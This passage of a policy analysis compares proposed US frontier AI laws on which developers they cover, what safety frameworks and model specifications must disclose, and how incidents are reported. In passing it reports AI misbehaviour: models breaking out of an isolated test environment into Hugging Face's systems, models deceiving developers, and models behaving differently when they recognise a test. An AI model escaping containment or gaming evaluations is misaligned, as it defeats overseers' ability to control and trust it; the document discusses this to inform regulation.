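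ARI's threshold is $100 million a year, while Ball's is $1 billion over three years, an average of $333 million a year. The gap is probably smaller than it looks because ARI counts only training. ARI also counts only the past year, so a company that trained a powerful model two years ago and now only sells access to it could no longer be covered, even if millions of people were still using the model.

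Revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford to comply. It is a poor measure of danger, since a model can help someone build a weapon whether or not its developer has paying customers. Coverage based on revenue also comes late. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in February would not become a large developer under GAAIA until the following January. Under the FRONTIER Act, the figures are checked on the first day of every month, although the 36-month totals still take time to build up.

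The number of users measures reach, so it is a sensible test for the model specification, a document about how a chatbot treats the public. It would be a poor test for catastrophic risk, because a model with a thousand users could do great damage if one of them used it to attack a power grid. Users are also hard to count. Ball's draft counts people in the United States who start a logged-in session or make an API call (a request sent by software) with the developer's system, which excludes people who use a chatbot without logging in. If another company builds an app on the model and sends its customers' questions through its own account, it is unclear whether those customers count. The draft lets the Federal Trade Commission write rules on how to measure users, which could settle this.

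### Five developers

The five companies below show how these tests differ. Two are examples Ball used in Hyperdimensional to explain the draft. Ball expected Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, to pass the 25 million user threshold but not the $1 billion research spending threshold. Safe Superintelligence is the opposite case, because it spends heavily on research but intends to release no product until it has built "superintelligence".

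The results depend on some assumptions:

- The leading laboratory trains models well above 10^26 operations, passes the FRONTIER Act's highest revenue and spending lines, and runs a chatbot with more than 25 million US users.
- Safe Superintelligence has spent at least $1 billion over 36 months, including $100 million on training in the past year, and has no revenue. Whether it has begun a training run above 10^26 operations is left open.
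- The companion-chatbot company has 30 million monthly US users, some of them minors, and has trained nothing near 10^26 operations.
- The efficient developer is hypothetical. It trained a strong model with fewer than 10^26 operations for $60 million, its only major training expense that year. It has no large parent company and fewer than 25 million US users.
- The small frontier developer is also hypothetical. It has trained a model above 10^26 operations and has $80 million in annual revenue. It spent $150 million on training in the past year and $400 million on all AI development over 36 months, and it sells mainly to businesses.

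| Developer | Ball: safety framework | Ball: model specification | ARI | State laws | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large | Large | Very large |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | No | Only if at 10^26 | Basic, if above 10^26 | No | Basic, if above 10^26 |
| Companion-chatbot company | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Efficient developer, $60 million model | No | No | No | No | No | No |
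| Small frontier developer, $80 million revenue | No | No | Yes | Basic | Basic | Basic |

Every design covers the leading laboratory, so the choice of test matters mostly for the other four.

Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so it could train the most powerful model in the world without having any obligations under GAAIA. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an analysis by the Canary Institute, which was preparing comments for the bill's sponsors, called this the "Ilya loophole" after the company's co-founder, Ilya Sutskever. It said the FRONTIER Act closed the loophole by removing the revenue minimum from the basic tier, and predicted that the public would find out what the company had been doing.

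That prediction looks too hopeful. In the basic tier, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to outsiders. A company that releases nothing would have to file only incident reports, which are confidential. Developers must publish a safety framework only in the large tier, which requires both $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory that sells nothing could spend $20 billion and still not be covered by that tier.

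The bill's definitions do not specify what counts as gross revenue. If interest counts, a company holding billions of dollars of investors' money might exceed $50 million without a single customer, but drafters shouldn't rely on that reading to cover the most secretive laboratories. Removing the revenue half of the large-tier test would avoid the question. The basic tier also has no registration duty, so the Commerce Department might not know that a developer in that tier existed until it reported an incident. The Canary Institute wants the sponsors to extend registration to this tier.

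Ball's spending test handles the case of Safe Superintelligence best, because it covers the company whatever the size of its training runs and does not require a model specification for a product that nobody can use.

Only Ball's model specification duty would apply to the companion-chatbot company, because only Ball set out to regulate ordinary use by families. The other designs concern catastrophic risk, so it is reasonable that they don't cover this company. A drafter who wants a federal bargain to address children's use of chatbots would need a separate test like Ball's, because adjusting a compute threshold would not achieve that. Ball's rule for language models designed primarily for children has no minimum size, so even a three-person startup making a storytelling bot for six-year-olds would have to publish a specification.

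No design covers an efficient, independent developer, although its model could be as capable as one that meets every compute test. If a large company owned the developer, Ball's draft would count the parent's research spending and probably cover the developer.

There is some justification for leaving out a developer that spends $60 million. A law that covered every developer spending that much would reach many companies whose models pose no unusual danger, and supporters of all these designs want to avoid burdening small firms. But this justification holds only if cheap models remain much less capable than expensive ones.

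ARI would apply its full regime, including government examination, to the small frontier developer, because its proposal has only one tier and the company meets both parts of the test. The state laws and the House texts would require only transparency and incident reports. Ball would require nothing, since the company's spending of $400 million over three years is less than half of the spending threshold.

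ARI describes its blueprint as limited to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". A company with $80 million in revenue may not sound like one, but it spent $150 million on training, and writing a safety framework would cost little by comparison. Continuous examination would be a heavier burden. The tiers in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act suit this company better than ARI's single threshold or Ball's high one, because the public gets some information about a model of frontier size without the company taking on every duty of a firm a hundred times larger. GAAIA's basic tier gives the same result, but only narrowly, since the company would not be covered at all if its revenue were $45 million.

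Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described GAAIA's binding requirements as falling on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This is correct for the framework and audit requirements, but the lower threshold determines whether a developer has any obligations. The Canary Institute estimated that roughly five companies would fall in the FRONTIER Act's very large tier.

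### Parents, subsidiaries and borrowed models

A company could easily avoid a threshold by splitting itself up, so Ball's draft and both House texts add a developer's figures to those of its affiliates. Ball's draft treats one entity as controlling another if it owns at least 25 percent of the voting interests, which is a low bar. If a cloud company that spends billions on AI research bought 26 percent of a startup, the startup would probably have to publish a safety framework even if its own research budget were $10 million.

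The House definition has the opposite problem. Both texts define an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this does not cover a parent and a subsidiary it owns directly. A court might well look past the drafting error, but a company with $499 million in revenue and a rich parent would have a strong incentive to argue for the literal reading. Adding "directly or" would fix the error. ARI's summary of its test does not mention affiliates.

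Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further to change its behavior, raises a harder problem. Both House texts count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, which stops a developer from splitting one large run into two smaller ones and calling the second an adjustment. But a startup that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $5,000 adapting it to answer legal questions would become a frontier developer if the original run counts toward its total.

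GAAIA's $50 million revenue minimum would have exempted it. The FRONTIER Act has no such minimum in its basic tier, so in closing one gap, the sponsors may have unintentionally subjected thousands of small businesses to reporting duties. The text can also be read more narrowly, so that the original run counts only for the company that performed it. The sponsors could write that reading into the bill, but a wealthy company could then take someone else's frontier model, add 9 × 10^25 operations of training and remain exempt. Counting the original run only when the new developer's own training exceeds some lower threshold would address both problems.

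Ball's draft avoids most of this trouble. It expressly makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version, but its $1 billion threshold exempts small firms from the framework duty.

None of the designs exempts open-weight developers. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it, and releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification that requires a new report. Ball's user count works badly for open-weight models because someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer doesn't log in to the developer's system. An open-weight developer could have 100 million American users, almost none of whom would count under the draft.

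Foreign developers are not exempt. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and its revenue and spending tests are not limited to the United States. Ball's spending test also has no geographic limit, but it relies on GAAP figures, which a foreign company may not produce. Fining foreign companies is harder than writing a law that covers them. A foreign developer that posts its weights online and has no American office or customers has little to lose by ignoring the law.

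ARI and the House texts also cover models that a company uses only internally. ARI points to evidence that such models can reach dangerous capability thresholds before any of them are public, and defines deployment to include internal use. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as release to outsiders and covers internal use through separate duties, most of which apply to large developers. The definition of deployment matters as much as the compute threshold for a company that releases nothing.

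### Falling costs and who can change the numbers

As chips improve, computing costs less, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations covers more companies, including some far from the frontier. Better algorithms, meanwhile, allow dangerous models to fall below the threshold. If they halved the computing power needed every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and soon afterward developers could match it without reaching the threshold.

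Dollar thresholds also weaken. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, which meets ARI's spending test. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost about $70 million, and a developer that did one a year would fall outside ARI's regime even though it met the compute test. Inflation has the opposite effect, slowly bringing smaller companies over a fixed dollar threshold.

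The designs differ in who may respond to these changes:

- **Ball** fixes both numbers in the statute. The Federal Trade Commission could define how to count users but could not alter the 25 million or the $1 billion.
- **GAAIA** would have the director of CAISI recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether key definitions need updating. California's law has a similar requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A recommendation does not change a threshold by itself.
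- **The FRONTIER Act** lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only upward. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision.
- **ARI** would require the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and adjust it as it becomes less accurate. Later, with CAISI's help, the regulator should replace it with a definition based on capability.

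The Under Secretary may raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but it cannot do that reliably. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. If a review found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commerce Department could publish the finding, but only Congress could lower the threshold to cover their developers.

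The one-way rule does protect small developers from an agency that wants to expand its own reach, and it leaves any expansion to elected legislators. That concern deserves some weight, particularly for companies deciding now whether to begin a training run. Congress could address it by setting a minimum threshold or by requiring a long notice period before any reduction. The bill already delays every change by at least 180 days. The Canary Institute goes further and asks the sponsors to reverse the power, so that the Under Secretary could lower the compute threshold but not raise it. That would fix the problem with algorithms but create one with cheaper chips, which is a reason to let the agency raise or lower it.

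ARI's capability definition would address the weakness of compute more directly, but it would give up some of compute's main advantage, which is that a developer can estimate it before training. A developer can measure capability only once it has a model to test, so it might not learn that it was covered until then. It would also have some incentive to test less rigorously. A regulator could keep a compute threshold to identify developers early and add a power to designate models that prove unusually capable.

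Even that would not extend ARI's regime to the efficient developer with the $60 million model. ARI requires a developer to meet both a compute test and a spending test, and its blueprint provides for adjusting only the compute test. If the regulator lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, or replaced it with a capability test that the model clearly passed, the developer would still be $40 million below the spending threshold.

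## Specifying what developers must disclose

Between them, the published designs call for four kinds of document, though none requires all four: a safety framework, a report on each new model, a model specification, and a confidential filing on how far AI has automated the developer's research.

### The safety framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks usually begin with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer tests each model for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters or restricted access, or stops.

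Ball gives the most detailed list of what a developer's framework must contain. The developer must describe its thresholds, how it measures them and what it will do when a model reaches one. It must set criteria for halting training or release and explain how it will judge whether a mitigation works well enough to proceed. The framework must also name an accountable executive, separate the people who evaluate models from those who sell them, and state how far outsiders could reproduce the tests.

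The FRONTIER Act's list is shorter and looser. The U.S. House text requires a developer to include "information relating to how" it identifies thresholds and tests models against them. Under a literal reading, a developer could explain how it chooses thresholds without publishing any. The list covers decisions to release a model or use it internally, but not decisions to stop training one. It also has no separate item for mitigations, although a later item refers to "such mitigation" and the bill's definition of a framework includes them. Ball's wording would fix all three problems.

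The House text is stronger on compliance. Developers must "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. Ball's draft requires developers to publish a framework but does not expressly require them to follow it. Ignoring a published framework would still carry some risk, since the FTC can already act against deceptive statements. But the agency would have to show that the document misled people, which makes this harder to enforce than a direct duty to comply.

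ARI asks developers to describe their tests, explain why those tests are sufficient, and state when they will notify federal authorities. Frameworks must also include conditions for stopping. If anyone disputes whether a mitigation is adequate, ARI would have the developer halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. ARI doesn't specify who may raise a dispute or how long the halt may last, so an examiner could avoid the 72-hour limit on ARI's emergency orders by disputing a mitigation. A statute would need to set a deadline for both the emergency orders and the halts.

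### Which risks count as catastrophic

In most of the designs, a framework only has to address catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term determines much of what a developer must write. In the definitions below, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Text | Amount of harm | How the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, committed without meaningful human oversight; escape from control |
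| GAAIA | The same numbers, without the single-incident limit | The same, except that help with a CBRN weapon counts if it is not publicly available |
| FRONTIER Act | The same numbers, from a single incident | As in GAAIA, plus help with a cyber weapon |
| Ball | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to money or property | A CBRN weapon; any cyberattack; a serious crime committed with limited human intervention; escape from control |

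The laws in New York and Illinois also have the single-incident limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted.

The difference between 50 and 100 people probably matters little, because developers write frameworks about kinds of events, such as biological attacks, that could kill far more. How the model contributes to the harm matters more. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write the code for an attack on a power grid, directs every step and causes $2 billion in damage. Ball's definition covers that risk, but California's covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. GAAIA had the same gap, which is odd because Bullock says Trahan supported that draft because of Mythos's cyber capabilities. The FRONTIER Act closed the gap by adding cyber weapons.

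The single-incident limit excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If autonomous AI agents carried out 40 unrelated thefts of $30 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. GAAIA and Ball's draft would apparently count the total, while California and the FRONTIER Act would not.

The FRONTIER Act also excludes information that the public can already find elsewhere, in much the same form, without using a foundation model. The exclusion makes sense for facts anyone can find in a textbook. It is harder to apply when a model combines public steps from fifty scientific papers into a working set of instructions that is not itself public. Combining the steps may be the help a would-be attacker needs most, so the bill should state that such instructions count as new assistance.

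ARI would require every framework to cover five subjects, rather than using casualty figures: CBRN and explosive threats, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The regulator could add subjects but not remove them. Nobody would have to estimate whether an attack would pass a casualty threshold, but "harmful manipulation" has no clear lower limit. ARI means large influence operations, particularly by foreign states. A statute would need to define them narrowly, because a federal standard for how persuasive a model may be would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

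### The report on a new model

A framework describes a developer's general practice. Developers also write a report on each new model, often called a system card or model card, that describes what happened with that model. The state laws already require such reports. California also requires developers to send assessments of catastrophic risk to its Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

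Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would cover the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer made under its framework. Developers in the bill's basic tier do not need a framework, so their reports might contain little beyond ordinary product information. If the sponsors want to know whether a small developer tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, they should ask for that directly.

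The bill forbids knowingly false or misleading statements in these reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not apply the same ban to frameworks.

Ball's draft leaves each developer to explain in its framework when it will run new evaluations and update its documents, and has no separate report for new models. ARI wants a system card with every public release and regular risk reports afterward. The later reports are useful because people find new ways to use a model and get around its safeguards long after its release.

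### The model specification and its annex on minors

Only Ball requires a model specification, which would set out the principles that govern the model's behavior, the rules that no user or business customer can override, and what the model does when instructions are ambiguous or the subject is sensitive. The developer would also explain how it uses the specification in training.

The specification must also state which instructions take priority when they conflict. Suppose a school builds a tutoring app on a developer's model and instructs the model never to write essays for students. A student then tells the model to ignore the school. The specification must state whose instruction prevails, and how both rank against the developer's own rules and against text the model retrieves with other software. Researchers could then test whether the model behaves as described.

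The annex covers users under 18. It must describe:

- every measure the developer takes to reduce minors' exposure to sexual content, help with self-harm and unlawful contact;
- the ages the product is meant for, and how the developer keeps other ages out;
- any parental controls, where appropriate;
- testing evidence relevant to minors.

These items require disclosure but set no level of protection. A company without parental controls can comply by saying so. That admission might still have consequences, since parents could choose another product and a lawyer could use the document in a negligence case. The request for "testing evidence" is weaker, because a company could describe one small favorable test. The annex would be much more informative if it also asked how many tests the company ran, how it chose them and how often the model failed.

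Developers must update the specification at least once a year and before material changes, and keep a public archive of earlier versions with reasons for substantive changes. Ball's draft does not require such an archive for safety frameworks, where it would be at least as useful.

### ARI's quarterly filings on automated research

ARI treats the automation of AI research as a risk that needs its own reporting system, for three reasons. First, faster research could speed up every other danger, perhaps beyond what regulators can follow. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so the government should start collecting information early. Third, researchers disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI will cause runaway progress or stall, and companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

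Each quarter, developers would report figures that outsiders can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each of four broad categories. Developers' own estimates, such as the hours of human research their AI systems replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report what share of their AI systems' output people examined.

As an illustration, suppose AI agents make 50,000 changes to a company's research code in one quarter, and employees review 1,000 of them, or 2 percent. The next quarter the agents make 200,000 changes and employees again review 1,000. The staff are doing as much checking as before, but the rate has fallen to 0.5 percent. A review rate does not reveal whether an employee spent an hour on a change or ten seconds. ARI therefore adds a test of meaningful oversight, which asks:

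- whether people can and do intervene before the company uses the output;
- whether the volume and speed leave time for real assessment;
- whether supervisors have enough information and resources;
- whether review procedures keep people in control of autonomous decisions.

ARI would require developers to file an update within four business days of discovering a material change in automation between quarterly filings. A company that learned on a Monday that a new model could run whole experiments unaided would have until Friday. The update would have to include measurements of the gain and list any safeguards the developer activated under its framework. ARI does not define a material change, so a regulator would have to. Without a numerical trigger, developers could disagree about whether their automation had changed.

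ARI's proposal would penalize companies for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for truthful disclosures or errors they correct in good faith. A truthful filing could still lead the regulator to impose tighter reporting duties.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower requirement would have large developers send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that had automated most of its research but judged the catastrophic risk low might barely mention the automation.

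### Publication and redaction

Public documents let researchers, customers and courts compare developers. Confidential filings can contain more, but they help only if someone capable reads them. The designs therefore mostly make frameworks public and keep the most sensitive operational information private. ARI would put every framework in a public catalog, keep the research filings confidential, and release public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

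Ball's proposal and the FRONTIER Act both let developers redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Both require developers to describe what they removed and why, and to keep the full text for at least five years. Ball's proposal also allows a confidential technical annex.

Ball's draft does not require the developer to send the FTC an unredacted copy, so the agency would first have to suspect a problem and ask for one. The FRONTIER Act does require the developer to send one to the Under Secretary, which makes excessive redaction easier to catch.

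The bill undermines this advantage by also allowing redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Most of a safety framework describes such mechanisms, so a company could redact much of the document under this exception. The Under Secretary may set standards for justifying redactions and could use that power to narrow the exception. It would be safer for Congress to limit the exception to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

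### What xAI published under California's law

California's law was meant to take what a legislative analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called "a very light-touch approach". Bullock supports that approach but warns that a company can cover every required subject without explaining much. He thinks xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, for example, complied with the law even though its framework was barebones and written in cursory, general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to require more.

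xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version in force when Bullock made this criticism, is better on biological and chemical weapons than that description suggests. It names the tests xAI uses and lists the steps toward a weapon that its filters are meant to block. Under the framework, xAI can release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and its dishonesty rate is below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

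Both limits are lenient. A model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK cases would pass. A model that answered 4 percent of restricted questions would also pass, even though someone who tried 20 times would have about a 56 percent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming independent attempts. xAI set no limit for cyberattacks and relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests. Under its policy, it could still release a model after a worrying test result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

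The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026, and omits both numbers and the named tests. Instead, the company promises to proceed only if it finds the risks "acceptable", and refers to risk tiers and safety margins without stating what they are. Outsiders therefore can't check a Grok model against this standard, as they could against the December limits. Other parts of the framework improved. The company now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and its security plans consider state-sponsored attackers as well as criminals. It also added harmful manipulation as a risk, following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

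Over the same six months, xAI became more worried about cyberattacks. In December it reported that its models were still worse than a human professional at offensive hacking. By June it was warning that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

The state laws do not prevent a change like this, because they require developers to publish material modifications but not to keep the limits they have announced. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The grades cover safety as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about frameworks. Mistral came last despite Europe's stricter rules, a reason to doubt that more regulation alone produces better practice.

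### Who decides whether a framework is good enough

A federal regulator could judge a framework by its clarity or its adequacy. A clarity rule would require every threshold to have a stated number or observable result, a named test and a stated response, so xAI would have to restore a number. Under an adequacy rule, the regulator could decide whether the threshold itself is strict enough and reject a dishonesty limit of 1 in 2.

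GAAIA would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model cards, as Bullock noted. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as a power to set minimum quality standards. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the Under Secretary to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks and review them annually. For new-model reports, the specific powers it grants cover approaches, formats and procedures. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow."

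"Minimum requirements" could mean requirements for clarity, adequacy or both. Bullock warned that courts have become skeptical when agencies claim broad powers from general language, so Congress should specify which it means. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock's doubts about state capacity apply to it too.

Ball's draft would let the FTC prescribe reasonable formats and adopt voluntary technical guidance from the Commerce Department into its rules, but it gives the agency no express power to set minimum quality. The draft's longer list of required disclosures partly makes up for this. A developer that omitted its thresholds or its criteria for proceeding, as xAI did in June, would probably violate it, though the FTC still could not object that a published threshold was too weak.

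That restraint is deliberate, since Ball's proposed findings call prescriptive regulation inappropriate while a technology is "still nascent", which fits the draft's preference for tort law. If a regulator required a particular test today, developers might keep optimizing for it after researchers had found a better one. This concern has technical support, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, as xAI pointed out in December, and a passing score can therefore be misleading.

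ARI argues in its statement of minimum conditions for a federal law that companies that benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. Developers would contribute their expertise, but the government would set the standard, using its own analysis, independent research and the results of examinations. Regular updates would deal with obsolete tests, and technical requirements could change as long as the public's margin of safety never fell.

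That last condition would be hard to apply because nobody can yet measure a frontier model's margin of safety precisely enough to compare two sets of rules. Under ARI's proposal, one developer's stronger practice could also lead to higher requirements for all developers. A company might then hesitate to disclose an expensive safeguard it was only trying out, or disclose one mainly because its competitors could not afford it.

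The xAI case is a good reason for a clarity rule, and Ball's own argument supports one, because the public learns little from a developer that promises only "acceptable" risk. The case for an adequacy rule depends more on who would apply it. Almost any agency can see that a number is missing, but a regulator needs technical staff to decide whether 1 in 2 is too high and what the limit should be instead.

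## Designing incident reporting

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, while safety frameworks and model reports cover what a developer plans and tests. The state laws, both House texts and Ball's draft all use the term "critical safety incidents" but define it differently, so a developer might have to report an event under one text but not another. Bullock loosely described the category as stolen model weights plus a model doing something "scary that seems catastrophic-risk-ish". Most of the disagreement is about which model behaviors should count.

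### What counts as an incident

Each definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. They differ on the other triggers:

| Text | Theft of model weights | Loss of control | Model deceives its developer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | If harm results | If harm results | If it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke deception | |
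| GAAIA | Yes | Yes | No | |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yes | Yes | If it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke deception | |
| Ball | Unreleased weights only | If it causes death, injury or property loss | Yes, except during evaluations | A model reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time |
| ARI | No definition | No definition | No definition | |

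The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that GAAIA, unlike the state laws, does not require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, for an incident to be reportable. A harm requirement keeps trivial events out of the reports, but it also delays warnings. If a thief copied a model's weights in March and first used them to hurt someone in October, the developer might not have to report anything to the state until October. Under either House text, it would have to report the theft soon after learning of it.

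The House texts have the opposite problem with loss of control, where the trigger is too broad. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a trigger without qualifying or defining it. An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder is arguably out of control for a moment, but that doesn't warrant a federal report. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce write rules on the format and procedure of reports but doesn't mention defining loss of control, so Congress should define it.

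A federal disclosure standard could borrow from existing executive-branch guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2026. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company was harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is not primarily a control incident.

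Only Ball would count the first time a model crosses a danger threshold as an incident, even if no one has misused the model. This trigger would give the earliest warning of any of the designs, and it would add little work because developers already test for their thresholds.

The November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would expand the July text to cover near misses and incidents that a developer should have known about, according to the summary from Trahan's office. The bill would still cover models that deceive their developers. The effect of both additions will depend on the bill text, which was not yet out when the office released the summary.

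Other drafters have already tried to define a near miss. The federal guidance defines one as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate bill, more narrowly covers cases where luck or outsiders, rather than the developer's own safeguards, prevented harm to national security or public safety.

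The narrower test is easier to defend. If a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon, the safeguard has worked, and reporting every blocked request would make the useful reports hard to find. The government should know when a filter fails, even if the user lacks the skill to follow the instructions. However, a developer might claim that a safeguard worked when its model reversed course by luck.

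### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The state laws and both House texts put the duty on every frontier developer, including those in the basic tier. The deadlines and recipients vary more:

| Text | Ordinary deadline | Emergency deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another authority with jurisdiction |
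| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | None listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison | The state |
| GAAIA | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 24 hours from discovery | Under Secretary; in an emergency, a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
| Ball | The developer decides | The developer decides, but it must be faster | The developer decides |
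| ARI | "Promptly" | No separate deadline | The federal government |

An emergency here means an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The California entries follow the statute's text as published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

Ball defines critical safety incidents in detail but does not require developers to report them to anyone in particular. A developer's published framework must state whom it will notify and how quickly, with "time-bound reporting" for most incidents and faster reporting when lives are at risk. Under these terms, one company could promise to tell CAISI within three days and another to tell its insurer within ninety. The draft gives the FTC no express power to set a common deadline. Leaving these choices to developers works less well for incidents than for frameworks, because a government can notice a pattern across companies only if the reports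 reach the same office.

ARI names the government as the recipient of incident reports but sets no deadline for reporting and does not define a safety incident. Each framework must also state when the developer will notify federal authorities about the risks it covers. ARI does set a deadline of four business days for updates on research automation. A statute based on the blueprint should also set a deadline for incident reports, since a company and its regulator could honestly disagree about whether nine days is prompt.

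The main argument for California's 15 days is that early reports are often wrong, because a developer has to work out what its model did before it can explain why. The argument for 72 hours is that a regulator may need to act, or warn others, before the explanation is complete. Drafters can largely avoid the choice by asking for a short first report and allowing corrections, as the FRONTIER Act does. Its first report must give the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the developer can amend it later. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Canary Institute's analysis, approved of the shorter deadline after the events of that July.

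The bill handles emergencies less well, because an emergency report can be due later than an ordinary one. The ordinary deadline starts when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief", but the emergency deadline starts only when it "discovers" the incident. If a company has good reason to suspect a dangerous incident at noon on Monday and confirms it at 9 a.m. on Thursday, an ordinary report would be due at noon on Thursday, but the emergency report would not be due until Friday morning.

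The July text also makes the ordinary reporting duty apply "except as provided" in the emergency paragraph. A developer could read this to mean that once it has called the police, it doesn't need to tell the Under Secretary. Local police are unlikely to know how to respond to a model that has escaped its developer's control. Congress should require both reports and start both deadlines when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

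Outside testers may see an incident before the developer does. ARI would require its examiners, who could eventually include accredited private companies, to report at once any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's framework covers. The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting duty falls on developers, so it would not bind companies they hire to build or run tests. The bill lets any member of the public file a confidential report, but the Under Secretary is required to review only those from developers. Reports from established evaluation companies deserve the same review.

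### Confidentiality and what happens next

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. For this reason, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has recommended finding ways to encourage candid and early reports.

Most of the designs keep reports confidential. California limits access to reports about internal use of models. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports and can then sue over violations. Ball's draft protects confidential business information that a developer "is required to submit" to a federal agency. Since the draft doesn't require incident reports, a company that sent one voluntarily might not get this protection, in which case it would have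 to rely on existing law.

Confidentiality won't help much if a company expects to be fined for what it truthfully reports. A drafter could extend ARI's protection for truthful filings on research automation to incident reports, while still allowing penalties for late or false ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day a report is late counts as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a report ten days late could cost a company up to $10 million.

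Confidentiality can also keep other developers from learning about safety problems. The Under Secretary would publish nothing about individual incidents and would send Congress the first anonymized summary in January 2028. The reporting section does not provide for warnings to other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar incidents. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report, Anthropic might not have looked. Congress should let the Under Secretary warn other developers about a new kind of failure without naming the company that reported it.

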